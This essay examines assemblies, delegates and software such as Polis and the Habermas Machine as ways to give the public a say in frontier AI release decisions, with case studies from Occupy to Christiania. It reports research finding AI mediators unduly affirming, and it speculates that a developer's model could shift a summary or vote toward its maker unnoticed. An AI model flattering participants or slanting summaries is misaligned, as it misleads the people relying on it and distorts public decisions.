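The assembly failed to reach consensus on the proposal two nights in a row, according to Democracy Gone Astray's *At Zuccotti Park, Conflict Arises Among Occupiers* (2011). It passed in late October by a large majority, according to a press account that dagblog quoted. The Nation's *The Fracturing of Occupy Wall Street* describes a kitchen volunteer named Nan who blocked the council proposal each time it came up, then voted against it. In theory, a blocker who lost the vote would leave the movement, but Nan went to every council meeting to stop the council from making progress, because she thought it was taking control of other people's lives.

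n+1's *Song for Occupations (Reprise)* reports that arguments about power, including which groups could join, paralysed the council. One meeting lost ten minutes because somebody objected that the timekeeper was sitting higher than everyone else. Meanwhile the general assembly, now meeting in a cold and nearly empty park, was passing practical measures such as $1,500 for building supplies, apparently because most of the disruptive people stayed away. The Nation's reporter, however, found that a few determined people had brought every recent general assembly meeting to a halt. The two reporters may have attended on different nights, but neither suggests that the council had relieved the pressure on the assembly.

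Barr (2012) reported for the Associated Press, in *1 year after encampment began, Occupy in disarray*, that the movement's New York meetings had descended into fistfights by the winter. The moderators went on strike, the minute-takers followed, and the meetings stopped. Marisa Holmes, one of the core organisers, told Barr that the meetings had become bureaucratic and "overly concerned with financial decisions", which were a large part of what the movement had set up the council to handle.

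This is weak evidence against spokescouncils in general, because the council first met only about a week before the police cleared the park. It then had to work among people who had just lost their shelter, some of whom suspected people who had an office of keeping money from them. The fights over membership are more informative, because a council that counts groups has to decide what a group is. New York's draft admitted any group that did regular work for the camp and accepted the movement's principles. If a council on AI used a similar rule and the same one-tenth threshold for blocking, a developer could stop a recommendation with a handful of small groups that looked independent, instead of needing 76 employees in the hall.

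The role of spokes was also somewhat unclear. The draft said they made no decisions, but the participants' account excerpted in Nonprofit Quarterly says the council consisted of "representatives from each of the working groups".

### Quebec's student strike

A 2012 student strike in Quebec was a harder test of mandates because it involved negotiating with a government. The province planned to raise annual university tuition by $1,625 over five years. At the strike's peak in March, about 300,000 of the province's roughly 400,000 college and university students had stopped attending classes. Local student associations decided whether to strike in general assemblies open to all their members, and many voted every week on whether to continue. Unlike open assemblies run by consensus, these used majority votes and were limited to students enrolled in the department or college.

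The largest coalition, CLASSE, held frequent congresses to which local associations sent delegates with instructions. Its spokespeople could state only the positions that a congress had adopted. In April the education minister refused to admit the coalition to talks until it condemned violence. Gabriel Nadeau-Dubois, a spokesperson, replied that he had no mandate to do that. For several days, newspapers and ministers treated his answer as support for violence. A congress adopted a statement on 22 April, and talks began the next day.

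On 5 May, after about 22 hours of bargaining, student negotiators and the government signed a tentative agreement. The tuition increase would stay, but a new council would look for savings in university budgets that could reduce students' other fees. The negotiators had promised only to put the offer to their members. Over the following week, the local assemblies rejected it by a wide margin.

The mandates let the negotiators bargain through the night without committing anybody, and let the members turn down an agreement they disliked. But the government had spent 22 hours with people who could not guarantee that their members would accept a deal. The minister resigned, and on 18 May the provincial legislature passed an emergency law restricting protests. The strikers got most of what they wanted only after the government lost an election in September and its successor cancelled the increase.

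The movement's formal limits on what spokespeople could say also did not stop them from becoming political figures. Nadeau-Dubois was one of the best-known people in Quebec by the summer, and he later won a seat in the provincial legislature. Jo Freeman had warned that journalists would pick leaders for a movement that refused to have any.

### The yellow vests' assembly of assemblies

The yellow vests, a French protest movement that began over fuel taxes in November 2018, had no delegates at first. The interior ministry counted more than 280,000 people at the protests on the first Saturday. When the prime minister invited a delegation to meet him two weeks later, two people came, and one left because the prime minister would not let them broadcast the meeting live. On 10 December President Macron announced concessions worth about €10 billion in response to the protests, although nobody had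 negotiated for the protesters.

A group in Commercy, a town of about 6,000 people in eastern France, had been holding daily assemblies in a hut on the main square. It had publicly rejected regional representatives and instead invited other local groups to send mandated delegates to an "assembly of assemblies". About 75 groups did so on 26 and 27 January 2019. A second meeting, in the port of Saint-Nazaire in April, drew delegations from more than 200 groups.

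Many delegates at Commercy were unsure whether they could adopt anything. Their groups had sent them to listen, debate and report, and some had given them no instructions on a joint declaration because nobody had written one yet. Burke had described this difficulty. A group can only give instructions on a proposal it has seen, and the delegates were meeting to write one. They agreed on an appeal and sent it back to the local groups for approval.

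The yellow vests showed that local groups with no central office can assemble hundreds of delegates within a few months. It is much less clear whom those delegates spoke for, because nobody had a list of the movement's groups or could tell what share of them had sent anyone. The later assemblies issued more appeals, but the government never negotiated with them.

### Local meetings without delegates

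The version now proposed for AI mostly does without delegates. Local groups meet to discuss a shared question and send in written results, which someone else combines. The main precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. A hundred people chosen by lottery deliberated online for 68 hours over twelve weeks. Anyone could also run a community assembly, using the same learning materials and a do-it-yourself toolkit.

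Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, report that over 400 organisations registered to hold community assemblies and that 1,300 people from at least 41 countries took part. That is about three people per registered organisation, so either many of the planned meetings never happened or most of them were tiny. Mellier and Wilson, who helped to organise the Global Assembly, see the numbers as evidence of demand, but they acknowledge that the project still needed a "clear mechanism" for collecting and analysing what the community assemblies produced.

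Results are harder to combine when groups choose their own direction. Dozens of local assemblies met in Brazil and Mozambique in 2025 and 2026, and Global Citizens' Assembly's *Local assemblies* describes how much they varied. Indigenous women leaders mapped the differences between their regions, young people in São Paulo talked about flooding and sanitation, and an Afro-Brazilian religious community discussed food and land in spiritual terms. These meetings were probably useful to the people there, but nobody could add up the results into an answer to one question. The page says only that local insights are "shared and combined" to inform the global assembly.

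A mandated delegate would have known what her group meant and could have objected to a bad summary before the text was final. When a group sends in a document instead, whoever writes the summary decides the final wording, and the group may never find out what happened to its point.

### A citizens' track for AI

On 6 July 2026, four researchers and campaigners published a white paper calling for a "citizens' track" in AI governance. It appeared as the UN opened in Geneva its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of international talks. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes three parts of the plan: public engagement organised from the top by global institutions, community assemblies organised from below, and "docking points" that connect them.

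A docking point is a fixed place in an official process where results from public deliberation can enter it. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) gives as examples input to the agenda before the talks and slots on the main agenda during them. Davies, who works for the British nonprofit Connected by Data and co-wrote the white paper with three others, intended these for a transnational citizens' assembly. Decentralised local assemblies would also report to the 2027 Dialogue. In his summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, he proposes that leaders create the docking points, funders pay for both the local assemblies and the institutions that link them, and practitioners write the materials.

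The white paper came with a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI from the previous five years, which had involved over 200,000 people in more than 95 countries. Public discussion of AI is therefore already fairly common, but it lacks a connection to people with power. A docking point would supply only part of that connection, because a slot on an agenda doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

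Davies cites an encouraging precedent from Britain, where the Department for Education commissioned a discussion of generative AI in schools in 2025. Teachers used a toolkit to run it in their classrooms, and within six weeks the project had gathered views from more than 1,000 students. Davies says it led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools, though his organisation worked on the project and he has an interest in saying so. The design had clear advantages, because a single department asked the questions, wanted the answers and was already writing the rules that the answers could change. A UN meeting of many governments has no comparable decision to make about a particular model.

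The organisers want hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next Dialogue, which Global Network Initiative expects to take place in New York in 2027. Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget at the end of July 2026. Citizens' Track on AI lists workshops that the campaign held in September online, in San Francisco and in Washington. The campaign planned to write a toolkit with volunteers during October. According to allai.events' *Community Assembly Toolkit Co-design* (2026), the toolkit is for independently organised gatherings where people learn about AI, discuss it, and choose messages and actions they want others to take forward.

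Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, sets out three formats.

| Format | Length | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever responds to an open invitation | Questions or views, noted informally |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours over one or two days | 15 to 50 people, invited with diversity in mind | Individual views, shared views and actions |
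| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours over four to six days | 30 to 100 people chosen by lottery | A report with recommendations |

Davies tried out a shortened version of the first format at a Women's Institute meeting in an English village hall on 1 September. Thirty-one people sat at six tables for an hour. They chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, heard a short history and discussed the near future. Davies had planned for them to share messages to decision makers and vote on the most important ones, but time ran out. He collected 15 cards, which nobody discussed. A document based on those cards would show the individual views of about half the room, but not what the group agreed on.

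Davies also reports that one participant told him his talk had put too positive a spin on AI, although he had been trying to balance hopes and fears. Some felt that the exercise pushed them towards engaging with AI when they might have preferred to reject it. If a toolkit had the same bias, it would affect every meeting that used the toolkit, and the combined results would make the bias look like public opinion.

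He also could not find a good way to prove that a meeting had taken place. People may not consent to a photograph, and a photograph without a reliable date proves little. Proof matters far more for a frontier model than for a village discussion, because a developer or a campaign would have a motive to invent meetings, and anyone with a chatbot could write plausible cards for a hundred of them in an afternoon. A delegate who has to turn up and answer questions is harder to fake.

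### How tightly to bind a delegate

Delegates would solve some of these problems, but the instructions they carry create others. Suppose 16 delegates at the top of the five-level structure are discussing an amendment to the access rules, and each delegate's instructions let her accept it 90 percent of the time. All 16 can accept it on the spot only about 19 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one has to go back to her group, and if the question goes down to the local groups and back up, that takes eight days. Tight instructions keep control with the people at the bottom, but they make it nearly impossible for delegates to negotiate, because a compromise is usually something nobody thought of beforehand.

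Groups can give their delegates more freedom by letting them accept a range of outcomes. The technicians might tell their delegate to accept any list of defenders that includes small hospitals. She could then settle most details herself. But an open movement usually publishes its instructions. New York's draft promised live broadcasts and full minutes of every council meeting. If the delegates later negotiate with a developer, the developer will already know the least they are allowed to accept and will have little reason to offer more.

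A delegate with no instructions can bargain freely, which effectively makes her a representative. She may be a better one than a politician, since her group can recall her after any meeting. But a local group in the five-level example can directly recall only the person it sent to level two. To remove someone at the top, people at the bottom would have to persuade three levels of delegates in turn, which would probably take longer than making the decision itself.

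Quebec's arrangement looks like the most workable compromise. The negotiators had room to bargain, but their signatures bound nobody, and the members decided whether to accept the result. An assembly on access to a model would hold one round of nine meetings to collect views and write a text, then a vote in every local group. If the text lacked a clause that hospital technicians wanted, they could not add it at that stage. They would have to accept the text without it or vote against everything else they had won. The organisers could avoid this by also letting each group record the change it wanted and counting how many groups asked for the same one.

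## Combining views with software

Working through delegates is slow because every change has to pass up and down through several levels of meetings. Software offers a shortcut by collecting people's views directly and combining them. Opinion-mapping tools such as Polis show where people already agree. AI mediators go further and write a text that everyone might accept.

### How Polis works

Polis is a free, open-source tool. An organiser poses a question and adds a few short statements to start with. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone else's.

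The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then groups people so that each person's votes are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Finally, it looks for statements that every group supports.

Suppose nine people vote on four statements about a disputed model (Y is agree, N is disagree).

| Statement | Persons 1 to 6 | Persons 7 to 9 | Total who agree | Score |
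|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Anyone who pays should get access | Y Y Y Y Y Y | N N N | 6 | 0.18 |
| B. Only approved defenders should get access | N N N N N N | Y Y Y | 3 | 0.10 |
| C. Small hospitals should wait no longer than big banks | Y Y N Y N Y | Y N Y | 6 | 0.38 |
| D. The developer should publish how often its safeguards fail | Y Y Y Y N Y | Y Y Y | 8 | 0.60 |

The software would put the first six people in one group and the other three in a second, mainly because of their votes on A and B. To score a statement, the software estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with it, then multiplies the estimates. If *a* of the *n* people in a group agree, the estimate is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The extra 1 and 2 stop very small groups from producing estimates of zero or 100 percent. The score is 5/8 × 3/5, or about 0.38, for C and 7/8 × 1/5, or about 0.18, for A. Six people agree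 with each of these two statements, but C scores about twice as high because its support comes from both groups.

A general assembly would treat the same votes differently. Under a two-thirds rule, A would narrowly pass, although all three cautious people oppose it. Under full consensus or a 90 percent rule, nothing would pass, because person 5 disagrees even with D. Polis gives a united minority something close to a block but doesn't let one person alone stop a statement, which seems like a sensible compromise for a large crowd.

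The method is still open to packing. If 18 of the developer's employees joined, voted for A and against D, and the software treated them as a third group, D's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.03, below A's. Organisers therefore need to check who is voting, as they would at the door of a meeting. The scoring also favours vague statements, which someone at a meeting could ask to have explained. For example, "The developer should act responsibly" would probably score higher than all four statements in the table, but it would give the developer no guidance.

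### Taiwan and Uber

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a project that volunteer programmers set up with Taiwan's government in the mid-2010s. In 2015, several hundred people voted over about four weeks in a vTaiwan consultation on how to regulate Uber. At first they split into one group that favoured Uber and another that sided with taxi drivers. Because participants could see the map of opinion, those who wanted their statements to win wide support started writing ones that both groups might support. Proposals on insurance and vehicle registration won broad agreement.

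The organisers then took these proposals to a live-streamed meeting, where Uber, the taxi associations and officials had to respond to them. The government adopted similar rules in 2016. By 2018 the organisers had counted 26 issues and reported that about 80 percent had led to government action.

This is a good record, but the software was only part of the process. The people with the most at stake still had to answer one another in public, and a ministry was already writing the rules. Participants also chose to take part, so the agreement across the map was only among people who had heard about the consultation and cared enough to vote. Anthropic used Polis in 2023 to collect rules for a chatbot from about a thousand Americans, but no developer is known to have used it to decide on a release.

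### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that somebody has already written. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

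About five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. The voting rule ensures that a view can't lose just because near-identical drafts of it split the vote.

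The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants rank those too. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each group mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. However, the mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

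The discussions also changed some minds. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in separate groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But groups converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having any mediator.

The machine's statements reflected minority views at least in proportion to the minority's size. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. The weight rose probably because people in the minority had more to criticise.

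The study had 5,734 participants, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review, wrongly describes all of them as a representative sample. Only the 200 members of a "virtual citizens' assembly", which met for three one-hour sessions, were representative. After discussion, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts. If most members of a group believed that Mythos 5.2 had deceived its testers in 43 percent of audits, the machine would probably include that claim in its statement of their common ground.

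### What later experiments found

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2024 experiment, but researchers have tested AI in other kinds of group discussion, with less encouraging results.

The closest test also came from Google DeepMind. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people into groups of three and gave them five minutes at a time to discuss how to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went. An AI facilitator joined the chat in some rounds.

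The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They mostly said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". This finding doesn't refute the 2024 result, because facilitating a five-minute live chat is a different job from drafting statements based on private opinions. But it means an assembly should not judge such a tool by asking people whether they felt heard.

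AI facilitators may be better at bringing out information. In an experiment reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. An AI facilitator got the least active members to participate more, and the groups shared more of what they knew. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final choice. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment, with 414 people, in which an AI facilitator serving the whole group did best at bringing out facts about the right candidate. Even then, only half of the groups had two or three members who had seen all of that candidate's outstanding qualities.

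AI can also be too agreeable to mediate well. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) studied private conversations that prepared people for a negotiation. The AI's messages contained affirming content 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 percent for human mediators. People who had talked to a human then rated the disputed issues as less important than before, which suggests they had become more flexible, while those who had talked to the AI rated them as slightly more important. In response, the researchers rewrote the AI's instructions so that it would challenge people more. Before using such a tool, an assembly trying to reach consensus would want to know whether this change worked, because people who become more attached to a demand are more likely to block a proposal.

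### Losing the minority

Summarising a large consultation differs from mediating among five people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and tested how well 18 language models summarised them. The models tended to under-represent minority views.

This is compatible with the Habermas Machine's result, though the two look like opposites. One dissenter in a group of five is 20 percent of the group, and the Habermas Machine predicts that person's vote on every draft and lets them criticise the winner. Six dissenters among 300 are 2 percent, and a model that has to fit everything into a page can leave them out without making the summary noticeably worse for anyone else. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a similar case, in which 200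 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood and a summary folds them into a general category such as "community impact". Earlier in the article, Weinberg credits these tools with preserving minority positions. Some tools may preserve them while others lose them, so organisers would need to test the one they plan to use.

Asking another chatbot to check the summary would not help much. When the researchers had general-purpose models rate the same summaries that people had rated, the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model they trained for the task reached about 0.48, which is still far from reliable.

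A rare comment may matter most to a release decision. For example, a single hospital technician might report that a safeguard would lock them out. A summary of public opinion could reasonably omit that comment, but a search for problems the developer has overlooked would need to include it. Organisers would have to tell the software which task to do, and probably have people read the unusual comments separately.

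### Engaged California

Engaged California, a state programme, is a recent American example. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes it as modelled on Taiwan's. After two pilots, it opened to all residents on 7 May 2026 with questions about AI and work. People filled in a questionnaire about their experience and suggested things the government could do. According to *Impact of AI on work* (Engaged California, 2026), the questionnaire closed on 2 July and small groups then met for live discussions. The plan was to choose group members who reflected the state's workforce.

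Engaged California had 2,706 participants, or about one in 14,000 Californians. That is more people than any consensus assembly could hear from, and about as many as gather in Glarus. The state announced the resulting report on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most popular themes were holding AI companies responsible for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

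One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and nothing else in the announcement relates as closely to release decisions. The themes are too broad to guide those decisions. A developer that wanted to release a model to everybody and a campaigner who wanted to stop the release could both accept "rules for safe use". But the state had asked about jobs, so nobody could expect the answers to settle who should have access to a cyber model.

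An earlier pilot shows how much human work a software summary can need. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes the office's work on 2,477 comments from 1,469 state employees about making government more efficient. The office planned to have an AI extract the proposed solutions from each comment, then rank them by popularity. This failed because the comments contained too much context and too many overlapping ideas, so the office sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead.

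Researchers first categorised a sample by hand, and the AI applied their categories to the rest. It usually gave a comment four subthemes or fewer, but when it couldn't identify a comment's topic, it sometimes applied all 65. Staff compared its labels with their own, rewrote the instructions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand. The office deserves credit for publishing these failures, which are also relevant to the idea of asking every local group to record the change it wants and counting the requests. If people write freely, software may not be able to match requests for the same change.

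### Do the tools weaken people's ability to deliberate?

Even an accurate summary can leave out much of what people gain from a meeting. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a 2026 paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues argue that assemblies also train people in skills such as listening, reasoning with evidence and reaching a shared judgement. They compare these skills to muscles, which weaken without use.

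One way to judge software tools is by what happens when people stop using them. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still do it without one, so the abacus strengthens the skill. If people get worse once the tool is gone, it was doing the work for them. By this standard, transcription and translation are almost harmless. A first-draft summary may be worth using if participants correct it themselves. Handing the discussion to a model and presenting the result to the group as "what you said" is much worse, because working out together what the group thinks is a large part of deliberating.

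The paper strongly criticizes the Habermas Machine because its participants never deal with one another directly, and doubts that the process counts as deliberation at all. It is less critical of Polis, which it considers a possible complement to meetings but a poor substitute for them, because voting on text loses tone of voice, facial expression and the emotion behind a view. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) similarly objects that the Habermas Machine gives humans a secondary role.

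Chwalisz and her co-authors acknowledge that researchers have not tested most of these tools, so the paper's verdicts rest mainly on reasoning. They cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading made people perform worse once the help stopped, but the participants were individuals doing exercises. The paper repeatedly uses software from Dembrane, a company run by one of its four authors, as an example of good practice. In one case, a citizens' assembly of 40 people in Luxembourg used the software to give each member a summary in one of seven languages, after facilitators had checked it. This sounds useful, but a favourable assessment is unsurprising given that author's role at the company.

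The importance of the argument depends on the assembly's purpose. A developer that consults people only once, to learn what safeguards they will tolerate, may not care whether taking part makes them better citizens. The loss is more serious if the same community will have to judge new models every year, because people who have only ever clicked "agree" will be poorly prepared to question a system card.

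### No queue, but no reply

Software lets a thousand people write during the same five minutes, which solves the turn-taking problem that defeats large meetings. Nobody has to ask a list keeper for a turn, speak in front of a crowd or get a night off work. People who would never object in a crowded hall can vote against a statement at home.

But the time saved on speaking is then needed for reading. Opinions in the 2024 experiment averaged 65 words, so a thousand of them would total 65,000 words and take about four and a half hours to read at an ordinary pace, which almost nobody will do. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the same point about AI mediation in general, that participants still have to read, write and come back, so their attention is the limit. In practice, each person reads a small selection or a summary, and the software chooses what goes into it.

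People who use this software also never have to answer one another. The man in Zuccotti Park who threatened to block the media group's request got his answer from a member of the finance group in the crowd. On Polis, his concern would have been a statement for strangers to vote on. The Habermas Machine might have added a sentence about financial checks to the group's text. Neither would have given him the finance member's answer.

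This matters most when one person has spotted a flaw that everybody else has missed. A general assembly can at least require the meeting to respond to the objection before it goes on. None of the tools described here requires this. Adding such a requirement would mean having a person read the objections and decide which need a reply, which is roughly what an IETF chair does.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable text is designed for the wrong goal. Tessler and his colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. An assembly on a frontier model could give a developer a helpful statement of this kind, such as "we agree on defenders and disagree about everyone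 else", but it could also write that statement without the software.

Taiwan's order of events keeps more of what a general assembly offers. People vote and add statements for a few weeks, and a meeting then covers the points on which the groups still differ and the objections nobody has answered. Participants would not have to spend limited meeting time discovering that nearly everyone wants small hospitals on the list.

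### When the developer's own model writes the summary

The Habermas Machine comes from Google DeepMind, which also makes the Gemini models. In the charity experiment, the researchers compared facilitators built on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. An assembly that used any of these tools to summarise a debate about releasing a frontier model would rely on a company with a direct interest in the decision. The same would be true of Landemore's plan to consult the public through chatbots if the chatbots came from these developers.

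AI facilitators could affect an assembly's decision even if the company did not cheat. Parisi and colleagues found that AI facilitators shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even when the overall level of agreement stayed the same. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. In a vote, a 5.5-point shift would move a proposal with 62 percent support past a two-thirds threshold, and probably nobody in the meeting would notice. The charities had no connection with AI companies, so the experiment can't show whether a model would favour its maker, but it suggests that participants could not be relied on to detect it if one did.

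In the 2024 study, Tessler and his colleagues checked the machine's statements for political slant and found no sign that it explained how opinions changed. But participants may trust such a system for poor reasons. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that people saw the machine as objective because they did not understand the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. A different voting rule in the simulated election can produce a different "common ground" from the same opinions.

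Running the same comments through models from several rival companies would catch a bias towards one company, but not a bias they all share, such as a preference they may have for looser rules on releases. Weinberg worries more generally that a few private companies control the tools that public bodies now depend on, and wants independent tests of whether a tool protects rare views and a ban on tools that fail. The Carnegie Endowment, which published the article, has a California office that helps to run Engaged California, so the warning comes from a publisher with reason to favour the tools.

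A public body could run its own model instead. It might not need a very powerful one, because the Habermas Machine, which used an older, smaller model with special training, performed better than a newer Gemini model that was only given instructions. Chwalisz and her colleagues point to public AI projects in Spain and Switzerland as possible sources of a model. Training the model and keeping it running would cost much more than a chatbot subscription.

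Whatever model they use, organisers can remove personal details and then publish the comments, the instructions they gave the software and the summary together. California's data office already keeps its instructions on record so that others can audit them. Publication would let participants look up how the software had classified their own comments and report mistakes. A developer's critics would surely read the rest of the material, and this may be the best protection available because they have every reason to look for what the summary left out.

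## Reaching a decision before a deadline

Publishing the comments and the summary lets critics check them, but checking takes days, and a developer may plan to release the model within weeks. Some assemblies have been very fast, despite their reputation for being too slow for such deadlines, and the conditions that made them fast are easy to identify.

### A strike vote in one evening

On 25 October 2011, police used tear gas against Occupy Oakland in California and cleared its camp. The next evening, more than 2,000 people gathered outside city hall, where the general assembly considered a proposal to hold a citywide general strike a week later. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Occupy Oakland protesters push for general strike* (2011), the facilitators told people to form groups of 20, discuss the proposal and vote. Speakers from the groups then reported to everyone. One teacher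 could not take time off from an understaffed school. A corporate employee warned that the wording would put off others like them. Several groups worried about people losing their jobs, or doubted that a week was long enough to organise a strike.

The result of Occupy Oakland's vote came minutes before 10 p.m., when the gathering would become unlawful. There were 1,484 votes in favour, 46 against and 77 abstentions. Proposals needed 90 percent support, not counting abstentions, according to San Francisco Bay View's *Call for GENERAL STRIKE Nov. 2* (2011). This one received about 97 percent, and 165 votes against would have defeated it.

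The assembly could answer the question with a yes or no, and it left the details to a meeting the next afternoon. The raid had angered most of the people there, so they already agreed on a great deal, and nobody disputed the facts. The main uncertainty was whether a week was long enough, which the assembly could find out only by trying, and anyone who disliked the idea could go to work on 2 November. Steiner (2011), in *#Occupy Oakland's general strike*, judged the strike a success for something organized in under a week, but admitted that it did not literally shut the city down.

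Organisers could ask an assembly on a frontier model a question as simple as Oakland's, but they could not count on participants already agreeing, and experts might well dispute the test results.

### A hundred days in Chiapas

The Zapatistas, a largely indigenous rebel army in the southern Mexican state of Chiapas, rose against the government on 1 January 1994. Ceceña and Zaragoza record in *Cronología del Conflicto, 1º enero* that peace talks ended on 2 March with an offer that included 11 changes to the law and 31 specific actions by eight ministries. The Zapatista negotiators took the offer back to the villages.

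*How the consultations with the communities was done* (1994), a statement by the Zapatista army (EZLN), describes the process. In every community with Zapatista members, an assembly studied the offer, discussed it and voted. Children over 12 could take part, and women made up about 42 percent of the participants. Each assembly then wrote a report giving the date, attendance, main arguments and votes.

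On 10 June, a hundred days after the talks ended, the army announced that nearly 98 percent had voted against signing. The communiqué appears alongside Bill Weinberg's *Zapatista Solidarity Actions Spread Throughout Mexico* (1994).

Outside events caused part of the delay. On 23 March the ruling party's presidential candidate was assassinated, and two days later the Zapatistas went on red alert, expecting the army to attack. They had resumed the consultation by 4 May, but the villages did not finish until 30 May, and the leadership took another 11 days to count the votes and publish its answer. These last two stages alone took at least 37 days.

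The time presumably went on reaching every village, explaining a long document and collecting the reports. Little of it can have gone on resolving disagreement, since almost everyone gave the same answer. An assembly on AI would face the same tasks however much its members agreed. Actual support may have been lower than the near-unanimous result suggests, because the army counted its own votes, and people in a village that supports an armed movement may hesitate to oppose it in front of their neighbours.

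### Christiania and the uses of delay

Christiania is a former barracks in Copenhagen that squatters took over in 1971. About 900 people live there, and they meet at a Common Meeting to decide by consensus on anything that affects the whole area, according to *Space for Urban Alternatives?* (Thörn, Wasshede and Nilson, 2011). In a chapter of that book, Amy Starecheski uses interviews with residents to reconstruct how they dealt with a series of government deadlines.

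In September 2006 the Danish state told the residents to accept its plan for legalising their homes, or it would carry out the plan without their consent. They held eight Common Meetings in eight weeks. They then responded by having a masked jester dance to a flute in front of the press, with the message that they said yes to development but not to the plan. More deadlines followed in early 2007. After a chaotic meeting of 500 people on 22 March, the residents met about eight more times, almost daily. Only 30 were left by the last meeting, which ended at three in the morning. They finally rejected the plan in June 2008.

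Some residents wanted the delay. Hulda Mader, who opposed the plan, told Starecheski that decisions could take months, "which is good for us and very bad for them". The residents already lived in the houses, so they stayed there each time a deadline was missed, and the state never sent the bulldozers they feared. Another opponent estimated that at one stage in 2007 about 40 percent favoured the deal and 30 percent opposed it. If the residents had voted, they might well have accepted the deal that they kept putting off under consensus.

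The developer can enforce a deadline for an AI model by releasing it on the planned day, so stalling would help opponents of the release only if the developer had to wait for the assembly's decision.

By 2011 delay had become riskier for Christiania too. In February the Supreme Court ruled against the residents' claim to the area. The state then offered to turn most of the homes into a public housing association or to let the residents buy them. On 27 April the residents barricaded the entrances and closed the shops because they needed "to stop to think", as The Copenhagen Post's *Christiania closes for business* (2011) reported. Thörn and his co-editors write that the residents decided to negotiate after three days and three Common Meetings.

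Christiania's residents reached *The agreement between Christiania and the state* on 22 June, eight weeks after closing the gates. That followed seven years of argument on the same subject, so the eight weeks are poor evidence of how quickly a new assembly could reach a decision. SBS's *Denmark wins its battle against its free living commune* reports three years of talks before the neighbourhoods took up the state's offer, a figure that presumably includes earlier rounds.

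In 2022 the state made the residents a "take it or leave it" offer to build affordable housing in the area. They could not extend the deadline, so they put the offer to a vote. The Copenhagen Post's *An “offer they couldn’t refuse”* reports that they met from six on a Sunday evening until at least half past one and accepted by "a fairly large majority".

### Three years for an internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force works by rough consensus, so a single objector cannot block a decision, but its documents still take years. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. Christian Huitema's review of 20 documents from 2018, published by the RFC Editor, gives a similar average of about three years and three months. *Making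 an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) gives six to eight years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the other two, but all three sources report that the process has become much slower since around 2000.

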